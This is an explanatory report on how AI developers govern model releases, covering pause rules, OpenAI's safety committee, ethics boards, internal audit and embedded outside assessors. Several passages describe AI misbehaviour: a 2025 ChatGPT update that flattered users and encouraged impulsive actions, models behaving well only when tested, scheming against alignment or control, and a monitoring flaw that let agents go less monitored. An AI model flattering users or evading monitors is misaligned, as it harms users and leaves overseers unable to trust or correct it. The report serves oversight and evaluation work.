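A board is in a stronger position if everyone has agreed on the rules before a dispute begins. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants companies to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who may override it. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. Sharma also wants the finance chief to work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay before the board approves a launch. Managers who bypass the rules would face clear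 penalties.

Such rules would change what staff regard as acceptable. Someone who joined a company knowing that a failed test means a three-month delay has less reason to revolt when the delay happens. The chief executive could also publicly promise staff not to campaign against a board that used its powers, which would make a later campaign more embarrassing.

Under Anthropic's published policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create the danger anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This checks the competition argument at the point where managers would find it most tempting. But Sharma points out that investors should still ask who ensures that the company obtains these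 approvals before it proceeds.

Outside shareholders also have limited power to enforce the trust agreement, which Anthropic published with its prospectus in October 2026. They can sue only if together they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that holding throughout the case. The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can also enforce the agreement, and an ordinary investor would normally depend on them to do so.

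Changing when employees receive their money would help too. In 2023 a single pending share sale gave nearly all of OpenAI's staff a reason to want the crisis over within days. A company can instead release shares in small batches and let people sell regularly, so that no single decision threatens everybody's payout. It could also withhold some of senior staff's shares until several years after a model's launch, giving them a stake in how the model turns out. Neither change would protect a board if a rival offered to replace whatever the company's staff would lose.

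Only a law that binds all rivals would remove both the risk that a competitor launches first and the risk that staff leave for an employer with looser rules. Such a law would have to reach foreign developers or give them a reason to cooperate, and officials would need to know what companies are building. Much of that information would have to come from the companies' internal tests and reports, so even a strict law would depend partly on their governance.

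## Safety committees and ethics boards

Before an AI developer releases a model, someone has to decide whether its test results are good enough. The directors of a large company can't study every launch, so some boards give the job to a smaller group with more time and expertise. Some of these groups can stop a release, while others can only advise managers, who can launch the model anyway, and OpenAI has one group of each kind.

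### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a six-step procedure for models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

1. Staff run automated tests and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for extra protection. It can ask for deeper tests first, including tests by outsiders.
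3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends a release, more testing or stronger protections.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

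The Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive can decide without it, and it has no power to "filibuster" a launch. The chief executive or his delegate also chooses the group's chair, who has the last word within the group, and appoints its members for one-year terms. A member who often argued against releases could lose the seat within a year. However, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so it would be hard for the chief executive to ignore the advice without staff finding out.

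Under the agreement with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release. Stokel-Walker notes that it can do so even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Without that provision, managers could answer any objection by pointing to thresholds they had set themselves.

The framework does not require the committee's approval before a launch, so the chief executive's decision stands unless the committee acts. The committee therefore has to learn about a problem in time to intervene. Under the first version of the framework, from 2023, the Safety Advisory Group sent its reports to the company's leaders and the board simultaneously, according to a passage quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2025 procedure, the group sends its recommendations to the company's leaders,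 while the committee has "visibility into processes" and a right to ask for more. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. These briefings are useful, but they come from the people whose decision the committee is supposed to check.

The power to reverse a single decision is still valuable. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed this power because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had tried firing him in November 2023, and most of them lost their seats.

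### The committee's members and record

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with four members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on projects he ran.

He left the committee that September, and it gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had kept his board seat through the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In November 2025 the committee still had four members, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

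Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation notes that he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also helped develop a technique for training models on people's judgements of their answers. He is the committee's second member who can read a technical safety report as a specialist. Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates frontier models. He has withdrawn from all model evaluations there and from anything to do with OpenAI, so his appointment leaves the government with less of his expertise.

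When he joined, Christiano wrote that he did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

By that standard the committee is hard to judge, because there is no publicly confirmed case of it using its power to stop a release. Kolter told a reporter in 2025 that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential (Fortune, 2025). He also said that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

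In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development work over safety. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

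The public record doesn't connect the committee to any of this. OpenAI's account of the pause, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), doesn't mention the committee, and neither does its *Safety overview* (2026). The company published the overview on 3 September, when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections.

Later that month OpenAI called off the October launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traces the decision to concerns that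 OpenAI's researchers had raised. The committee may have supported the researchers, or the chief executive may have agreed without pressure.

A committee's veto could be effective even if nobody has seen it used, because managers who expect questions may fix a model before the committee sees it. But managers may instead have learned that the committee never objects, and outsiders cannot tell which is happening. To help them judge, the committee could publish each year how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed or changed, and how often it asked for information it did not get. Those numbers would reveal very little about any particular model.

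### Who decides at other developers

Anthropic's policy leaves most judgements about risk to the chief executive and a designated officer. Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say over a release.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each published a safety framework that left release decisions to executives or internal councils. Companies revise these documents often, so current practice may differ.

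| Developer | Who decides | Who else can stop or must approve a release | What the documents leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The Safety and Security Committee can halt it | Whether the committee sees every report before launch |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a designated officer judge the risk assessment | The board and the trust, if the case leans heavily on what rivals do | Who has the final say on a dangerous model |
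| Google DeepMind (2025) | An "appropriate" internal governance body | Several internal councils can review the plan | Who sits on the councils |
| Meta (2025) | A leadership team, after specialists review the risks | The same team can demand more tests or protections | Which leaders take part |
| Microsoft (2025) | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The board has general oversight | When directors would step in |

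Microsoft and DeepMind have also had separate ethics bodies. Microsoft's AETHER Committee advised its leaders on AI, and DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversaw its human rights policy, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). DeepMind's committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. So an internal committee can influence a launch, but its members are employees and the company can dissolve it.

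OpenAI's committee has the clearest power on paper to overrule the company's executives. The usefulness of that power depends on how often the committee forms its own judgement.

### What a second review adds

Suppose a company releases a new model only if its managers and a committee both approve it. Each review misses 30 percent of dangerous models and blocks 10 percent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, adding the committee to the managers' review reduces the share of dangerous models released from 30 to 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), but increases the share of safe models blocked from 10 to 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

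Now suppose the committee copies the managers' verdict half the time. Overall, 19.5 percent of dangerous models then get through, the average of 30 percent when it copies the verdict and 9 percent when it doesn't. The share of safe models that pass rises to 85.5 percent.

A committee that reviews only every other launch gives the same result. A fully independent committee that reviews every launch but can only advise also gives this result if managers ignore half its objections. Managers would approve 30 percent of dangerous models, the committee would object to 70 percent of those, and managers would heed half the objections, so 19.5 percent of dangerous models would again be launched.

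| The committee's review | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 90% |
| Independent and binding | 9% | 81% |
| Binding, but copies the managers half the time | 19.5% | 85.5% |
| Independent and binding, but covers half of launches | 19.5% | 85.5% |
| Independent, but managers ignore half its objections | 19.5% | 85.5% |

A company that gives its committee a veto but fills the committee with people who tend to agree with management may get no more protection than it would from independent advisers it often ignores.

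When the same people sit on a company's board and on its safety committee, the committee is at risk of copying the managers' judgment. A director who has already approved a launch date and a revenue forecast may find it hard to look at the model afresh a week later, even in good faith. Such directors also know the company better, but that may not make up for the copying. Suppose the managers miss 30 percent of dangerous models and the committee copies them half the time. Even if the committee caught every dangerous model when it judged for itself, 15 percent would still get through.

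Overlapping membership does not necessarily lead to copying. A director who hears in a board meeting that engineers are rushing may ask the committee's best question because of it. A committee made up entirely of outsiders will still make the same mistakes as managers if both rely on the same flawed test. The committee needs some evidence of its own, perhaps from an outside tester whom it chooses and who reports to it directly.

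OpenAI could reduce the risk of copying without removing any committee members by letting those who are not company directors delay a launch for 30 days on their own. A longer delay would require the whole committee's agreement. Kolter and Christiano could then act on a warning before persuading colleagues who had helped approve the business plan.

An independent committee prevents more dangerous releases but also delays more safe ones. Suppose the company proposes 100 releases, ten of them dangerous. With an independent committee, about one dangerous model would get through and the company would block about 17 safe ones. With a committee that copies half the time, about two dangerous models would get through and the company would block 13 safe ones. Independence thus prevents one more dangerous release and causes about four more unnecessary delays. That is well worth it if the danger is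 help with a biological weapon, but much less obviously so if the danger is a chatbot fault that the company can notice and repair within days.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was excessively flattering and agreeable. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger people's mental health, and began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

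OpenAI said in May that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but had not specifically reported flattery. The company had no pre-launch test for flattery. Its existing tests gave good results, and people who tried the model in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

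The trial was a poor guide because people often enjoy flattery, so users' approval was partly a response to the flattery itself. OpenAI had also begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened other training that kept flattery in check. The testers had judged the model separately and were right, but their role was only advisory.

OpenAI then said that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release even if nobody could measure them precisely. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. This is the company's own account of its mistake and its remedy. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that bad behaviour can now stop a release, although that decision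 was easier because the model had failed tests. It would be harder to block another model that passed every test but made a few experienced people uneasy.

OpenAI's formal release procedure did little to address the flattery because the company designed it for much larger harms. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had published the version of its framework that stopped covering persuasion, on the ground that it did not meet the definition of severe harm. The company said it would study models' effects on emotional well-being separately. The Safety Advisory Group therefore had no clear duty to examine whether an update made ChatGPT too agreeable.

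According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's approach to harmful manipulation was still "exploratory" in May 2026. The document treats this harm mainly as influence operations and election interference, and OpenAI prefers monitoring for it after release to testing for it beforehand. Monitoring worked reasonably well for the flattery, since OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the update quickly. It is less suitable for harm that builds up over months of conversation with one user.

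The Safety and Security Committee has a wider remit than the Safety Advisory Group, covering safety practices across all of OpenAI. It could ask for a report on flattery before every major update and insist that someone with clinical experience write it. A committee that spends most of its time on hackers and pathogens is unlikely to request such a report unless present harms are regularly on its agenda.

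### What an ethics board is for

Some companies have set up ethics boards to get a broader or more independent view. Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They identify five choices a company must make when setting one up: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. Three well-known boards differ greatly in these respects.

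| | Google's council (2019) | Axon's board (2019–2022) | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advice on advanced technology | Advice on AI in policing products | Rulings on content on Facebook and Instagram |
| Legal structure | Outside advisers | Outside advisers | A separate trust and company |
| Members | 8 | 11 | 22 |
| Decisions | Not binding | Not binding | Binding on content decisions |
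| Time and pay | Four meetings a year planned | Two meetings a year, with modest fees | Part-time, reportedly with six-figure pay |

Schuett and colleagues list six jobs that an ethics board could do: advise the directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret the company's ethical principles, and receive concerns from staff. They regard the release decision as one of the most important points to intervene. They see less value in having the board review risk management if the company already has internal auditors, and they warn that extra reviewers can backfire because other teams may check a model less carefully if they expect the ethics board to catch their mistakes.

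Interpreting a company's principles can have practical consequences. For example, a board could rule that releasing an easily misused model would break Google's principle to "be socially beneficial". This works only if staff and managers take the principles seriously. Otherwise the board may serve mainly as publicity, a practice known as ethics washing.

The failure at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, shows why an ethics board's responsibilities need to be specific. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools, without first consulting its ethics board about them. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The board had existed for three years and published annual reports, but the company could still bypass it on a very controversial product. If a charter had listed the decisions that required consultation, a director or employee could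 have pointed to the breach before the announcement.

Axon halted work on the drones as the resignations became public, so the members influenced the company, but their resignations ended the board. Later that year Axon created a new council to comment on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens".

### Where the board sits and who joins it

Employees who serve on an ethics board know whom to ask and can get information more easily. But they may find it hard to oppose a profitable launch, and managers can punish them or disband the board. An external board is more independent, and a contract can oblige the company to follow its rulings, but it will probably take longer to learn how the company works.

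Meta used two legal entities to partly separate itself from its Oversight Board. It funds a trust and appoints the trustees. The trust funds a separate company, which the trustees manage and which hires the board's members. Board members who may rule against Meta are therefore not on its payroll, although the money ultimately comes from Meta.

An external board could serve several developers, which Schuett and colleagues think might help it gain expertise and spread its costs. Sharing a board could also make it harder for a developer to use the excuse that a rival faces easier reviewers. But one bad judgement about a type of risk would affect every developer that relied on the board.

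A board's first appointments can determine whether it survives. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 with eight members, two of whom were so controversial that employees petitioned to remove them. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed the council a week after announcing it, before any of its four planned meetings.

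A special committee to choose the first members, like the one Meta used, gives the company time to discover objections to candidates in private. The board should preferably choose later members itself, because a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's direction. Google's council lost the trust of employees, which suggests that companies should consult them too.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that most ethics boards have technical, ethical and legal expertise, and include members who represent the people AI systems are most likely to harm. Directors are more likely to listen to senior members, which is especially important for a board that can only advise, but junior members often do most of the work. A large board can handle more cases, but its members will find it harder to agree.

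Members also need protection after they join. A company should not be able to remove someone for a decision it dislikes, and any removal should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have weak protection by comparison, because they depend on the chief executive for reappointment every year.

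### Votes, binding decisions and resources

When some board members are absent, the voting rules can determine the outcome. Suppose a board has ten members, seven attend an urgent meeting, and four vote to halt a launch. If the rules require a majority of those present, the launch is halted. If they require a majority of all ten members, halting it takes six votes and the launch goes ahead, so the three absences have the same effect as votes for the launch. A company could reverse this by requiring the board's approval for every launch, so that absences would count in favour of caution.

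Meta's board decides by a majority of those present. Its rules normally require eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting and two days' notice for a remote one, but allow less in an emergency. A board that reviews AI releases needs similar emergency powers, and its members must be able to call a meeting themselves. Google's four planned meetings a year would have been too few for a developer like OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and meant to release the next version in October.

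Schuett and colleagues expect boards with binding powers to reduce risk more than boards without them, but they expect few companies to agree to them. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with such powers, Meta's, and its powers covered only content. It could order Facebook to restore a post but could not stop Meta from releasing a model. Posts are also easier to review because the board can correct the company's decision afterwards. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy them and no board can reverse the release.

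If a company defies an external board's binding ruling and launches anyway, the worst legal result is usually a payment for breach of contract. A developer that expects $900 million from a launch might accept a $50 million penalty, so the contract would have to set the payment high enough to deter a launch. The company's directors might also keep a right to overrule the external board. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the directors should need at least as large a majority as the external board had, so that a narrow vote could not overturn a nearly unanimous objection.

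A board that can only advise can still put pressure on the company by publishing its advice, and its members can threaten to resign. Employees may support them by pressing the company too, as Google's employees did when they opposed two of the appointments to its council. Publishing a warning is probably the most useful option for a board that expects to continue, but the company must agree in advance that the board may publish without permission. The board could leave out details that would help an attacker.

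The last choice is how much to pay members. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus travel expenses and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, so a member who attended two meetings in a year earned $15,000. That is reasonable for occasional advice on a product, and it leaves members financially free to resign, but it is too little to live on. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six figures, which allows for much more work, but those who come to depend on the income may be more reluctant to offend the company that ultimately provides it.

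Reviewing frontier models would take far more time than Axon's board had. If a member needed 40 hours to examine the evidence on one model, and the developer released twelve models a year, the member would need 480 hours a year, or a little over nine hours a week. Two eight-hour meetings would provide less than half the time needed for one model. Part-time members could manage the work if they had staff to prepare it and money to commission their own tests. Without those, they would spend most of their hours reading what the company had chosen to send them.

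## Risk officers, internal audit and outside assessors

A safety committee learns about a model mainly from the people whose work it is supposed to check. Boards in older industries have the same problem, so many companies divide risk work among three groups, one of which reports to the board instead of management. In 2026 some AI developers also began letting outsiders work inside the company.

### The three lines model

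The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, publishes the standard version of this division, known as the three lines model. The first line is the people who make and run the product, who carry the main responsibility for its risks. The second line is risk specialists, who help the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal auditors. They don't build products or set limits, so they can assess the other two lines without assessing their own work.

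Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should copy this established practice instead of inventing their own. At a developer, the tasks could be divided like this:

| Line | Who | What they do | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Teams that train models and build products | Build safeguards, run routine tests, fix faults | Heads of research and product |
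| Second | A risk function under a chief risk officer | Set tests and limits, challenge release plans | The chief executive, with regular reports to the board |
| Third | Internal auditors under a head of audit | Check whether the tests and controls work | The board, usually through its audit committee |

The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are and what the company is doing about them. The head of audit tells the board how far it can trust that account, and would report, for example, that the method for measuring a risk is flawed.

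Most listed companies use the model, which is especially common in finance. Schuett found no public evidence that any frontier developer had a chief risk officer or an internal audit function, though he cautioned that some might have them without disclosing it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) still found little evidence that anyone was checking how these companies govern risk as a whole. Outsiders mostly tested particular models or certified specific security measures.

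### A weapons filter and a teenager's chatbot

Suppose a developer's model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Engineers in the first line build a filter, a second model that checks each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. They connect it to the product and fix it when people find ways around it. They also have a launch date to meet, and the product gets worse if the filter blocks too many harmless questions from biology students.

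The second line hires virologists to write 2,000 dangerous requests, many of them disguised, and requires the filter to stop at least 99 percent of them. The filter stops 1,990, or 99.5 percent, and the chief risk officer tells the board that it has passed.

The auditors first ask where the requests came from and learn that the engineers had already used 1,500 of them to train the filter. The filter stopped all of those but only 490 of the 500 it had not been trained on, so it scores 98 percent on unfamiliar requests and fails, although nobody lied to the board. The auditors then examine the product and find that a service for business customers bypasses the filter. If a tenth of dangerous requests go through that service, the filter stops only about 88 percent of the total (0.98 × 0.9).

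Both findings go to the board, which can delay the launch until the risk function has run a new test. The auditors should not repair the filter themselves, because next year they would have to audit their own repair.

The same three groups can handle protections for minors. A product team builds a system that estimates users' ages and gives those under 18 a more careful version of the chatbot. The risk function, with advice from clinicians, limits how many teenagers the system may mistake for adults and how often the careful version may respond badly to a mention of self-harm. Suppose the system recognises 90 percent of teenagers, and the careful version responds well in 95 percent of difficult conversations. Teenagers then get both the careful version and a good response in only 85.5 percent of their difficult conversations. If the product team reports only the 95 percent, the figure is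 true but leaves out the teenagers whom the system mistook for adults.

Auditors have more evidence here than they do for the weapons filter. They can sample parents' complaints and trace whether each one reached the risk function and whether anyone changed the product. They can also check whether the product team switched off protections for some users during an experiment meant to increase use. Somebody who gets a recipe for a pathogen past the filter won't complain, so an audit of the filter depends far more on the quality of the company's own tests.

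### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett gives several reasons to doubt a developer's tests. The company may never have tested for a particular ability, and laboratory results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. The people who built the model often run the tests too, and they may unintentionally play down a bad result. A model could also learn to behave well only when it is being tested. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and try to predict later results from earlier ones to gauge how informative the tests are. They could also hire outside hackers to attack the company's security.

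Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, including any promise to pause work if protections are inadequate. A pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the protections are good enough. Schuett also worries that staff will tick the boxes without doing the work. Auditors who attend meetings and interview staff have a better chance of noticing these problems than directors who read a summary. He also proposes letting employees bring concerns to the auditors, who are independent of management but can keep the company's secrets.

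He uses OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as his example of what can happen when a board and its managers know different things, although he says it is hard to tell what auditors would have changed. They could have told the directors whether the chief executive's account of the company's safety processes was accurate. That might have given the board a better case to put to employees, but it would not have stopped Microsoft from offering them jobs.

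Schuett concedes that auditors can slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment and delayed the release by more weeks or months. But he argues that haste can also be expensive. Alphabet's shares fell 9 percent, wiping out $100 billion in market value, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Investors could see those mistakes the same day, however. They are less likely to punish a company for a danger that is not yet visible, so the example is weak evidence about catastrophic risks.

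Executives can also informally influence what internal auditors look at and how they word their findings, even when the head of audit reports to the board. Schuett therefore sees outside auditors and testers as a necessary complement.

The remaining difficulty is that few people know both AI and auditing, and when Schuett wrote there was no established method for auditing a frontier developer. He suggests that companies train some professional auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. This lack of skill looks like the most dangerous of the limits he lists, because an auditor who does not think to ask where the 2,000 requests came from will reassure a board that ought to be worried. A company may also want an audit mainly for appearances, which Schuett acknowledges by mentioning a similar concern about financial audits.

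He does not think the weaknesses outweigh the benefits, but he doesn't want to rely on companies to set up an internal audit function voluntarily. Regulators in other industries, including banking, already require one.

### How a developer could build one

Gomez and colleagues turn Schuett's argument into a set of practical choices. The head of audit would propose a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it. The plan could cover three levels:

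- **The model:** do its tests and safeguards work?
- **The systems around it:** can the company control access, detect misuse and protect the model from theft?
- **Governance:** who can approve a release, override a failed test or take a concern to the board?

In the invented case, the familiar test requests are a finding about the model, while the service that bypasses the filter is one about the surrounding systems. In a governance audit, the auditors would have asked who had the authority to launch that service without a filter.

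Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, disrupt launches and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. They also don't protect against theft of the model. Governance changes slowly, so an audit of it is cheaper and stays useful for longer. Auditing all three levels is expensive, but one audit may reveal a weakness that another misses.

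The company can employ all its auditors itself, hire a firm to do the whole job, or employ a head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Letting its own staff see secret material carries less risk of a leak, but outsiders depend less on its managers. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement because the company can give different auditors different levels of access. Its own auditors could examine the most sensitive code, and a visiting virologist could review only the tests that require a virologist.

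Whoever assesses how a developer manages risks would report directly to the board. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, already requires companies to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't specify whether internal auditors or somebody else should make the assessment.

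How often to audit depends on how fast the subject changes. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit of the weapons filter would cover fewer than one model in three. An annual audit may be enough for the rules on who can override a test, while auditors might need to check access logs continuously. Each extra audit also takes time from the safety staff whose work it examines.

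Auditors need access to company information to do any of this. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds: policies and organisation charts; written procedures and internal reports; interviews and incident records; and technical material such as logs and code. Auditors who saw only the policies and reports would have approved the filter. To limit leaks, a company can let auditors read the most sensitive material in a secure room or for a limited time.

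### When safety staff answer to the head of research

Internal auditors have a clear rule about independence, but the second line has to work with the first every day. OpenAI merged its safety work into its research organisation in July 2026. A report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for catastrophic risks, remains disputed.

Putting safety and research together lets safety researchers hear about a model's odd behaviour early and influence how the company trains the next one. The three lines model allows for this, since the second line is supposed to help the first. But the person who sets a limit and the person who has to meet it may then have the same boss, whose own success depends on producing better models.

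Suppose the filter scores 98.6 percent, just below the required limit, on the Friday before a Monday launch. A risk officer who reports to the board can tell the directors that the filter failed, but one who reports to the head of research must first persuade someone who wants the launch to go ahead, and the board may hear only that the filter nearly passed. Who sets the risk officer's pay, and whether the head of research can change the limit after seeing the result, would matter much more than the team's name.

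Concerns from OpenAI's own researchers led the company to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which is some evidence that the merger did not silence them. Outsiders would learn more about the second line's independence from a model with borderline test results than from one that had clearly failed.

OpenAI could leave research on safety methods where it is and move only the limits and the final tests to a chief risk officer outside research. That would keep most of the benefits of the merger. OpenAI could also do much to settle the dispute over the preparedness team by publishing who now runs the tests in its framework and whom they report to.

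### From testing models to working inside the company

Outside testers have mostly worked on models shortly before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it let several of them read the model's raw reasoning. It offered all testers payment, which some declined, and payment never depended on the results. Testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything.

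Such tests come too late for dangers that arise during development, such as the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

An embedded assessor works inside the developer, usually in its offices, and has access to its internal systems, staff and records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice at frontier developers to March 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks. The assessor attacked part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting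 made the system misclassify agents' activity, so they were much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could ask how the company had compiled its data and request more complete records. But even on site, they could not question the model involved or look directly at some of the infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

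### The promises of September 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that independent evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms but made no commitment as definite.

Charnock and colleagues propose a demanding interpretation of that phrase. Assessors would see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. The assessors would stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from these reports, but not findings that made it look bad. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's trust and, if other measures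 failed, to a government.

Developers have reasons to limit assessors' access. An assessor who overhears a conversation about a new training method could take what they learned to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, secure rooms and a waiting period before assessors may work for a rival. They argue that an assessor under these restrictions could be less of a risk than an employee who can leave directly for a competitor. Legal exposure is harder to remove. A court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer could likewise be made to hand over an assessor's records. Ten states are suing OpenAI, so its lawyers have reason to be careful about what assessors write down.

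Later in September OpenAI published its own priorities and principles for outside assessors. They include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's public claims were wrong, because the public would keep relying on those claims.

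### OpenAI's November pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its task as finding out whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo also wants to know whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during the developer's internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

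METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on a separate study of the company's monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and comments that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well improve safety, but it is closer to the second line than to an independent check.

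The fourth organisation, Transluce, is a nonprofit research lab that will review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. It published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's and Apollo's terms are considerably narrower than those Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation |
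|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December | Continuous |
| Access | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; conversations with approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | The same as staff who do similar work |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request cuts to confidential material | One report, on released models only; OpenAI may request cuts | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow rights to cut |

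Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a place to work. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can approach the committee directly if that fails.

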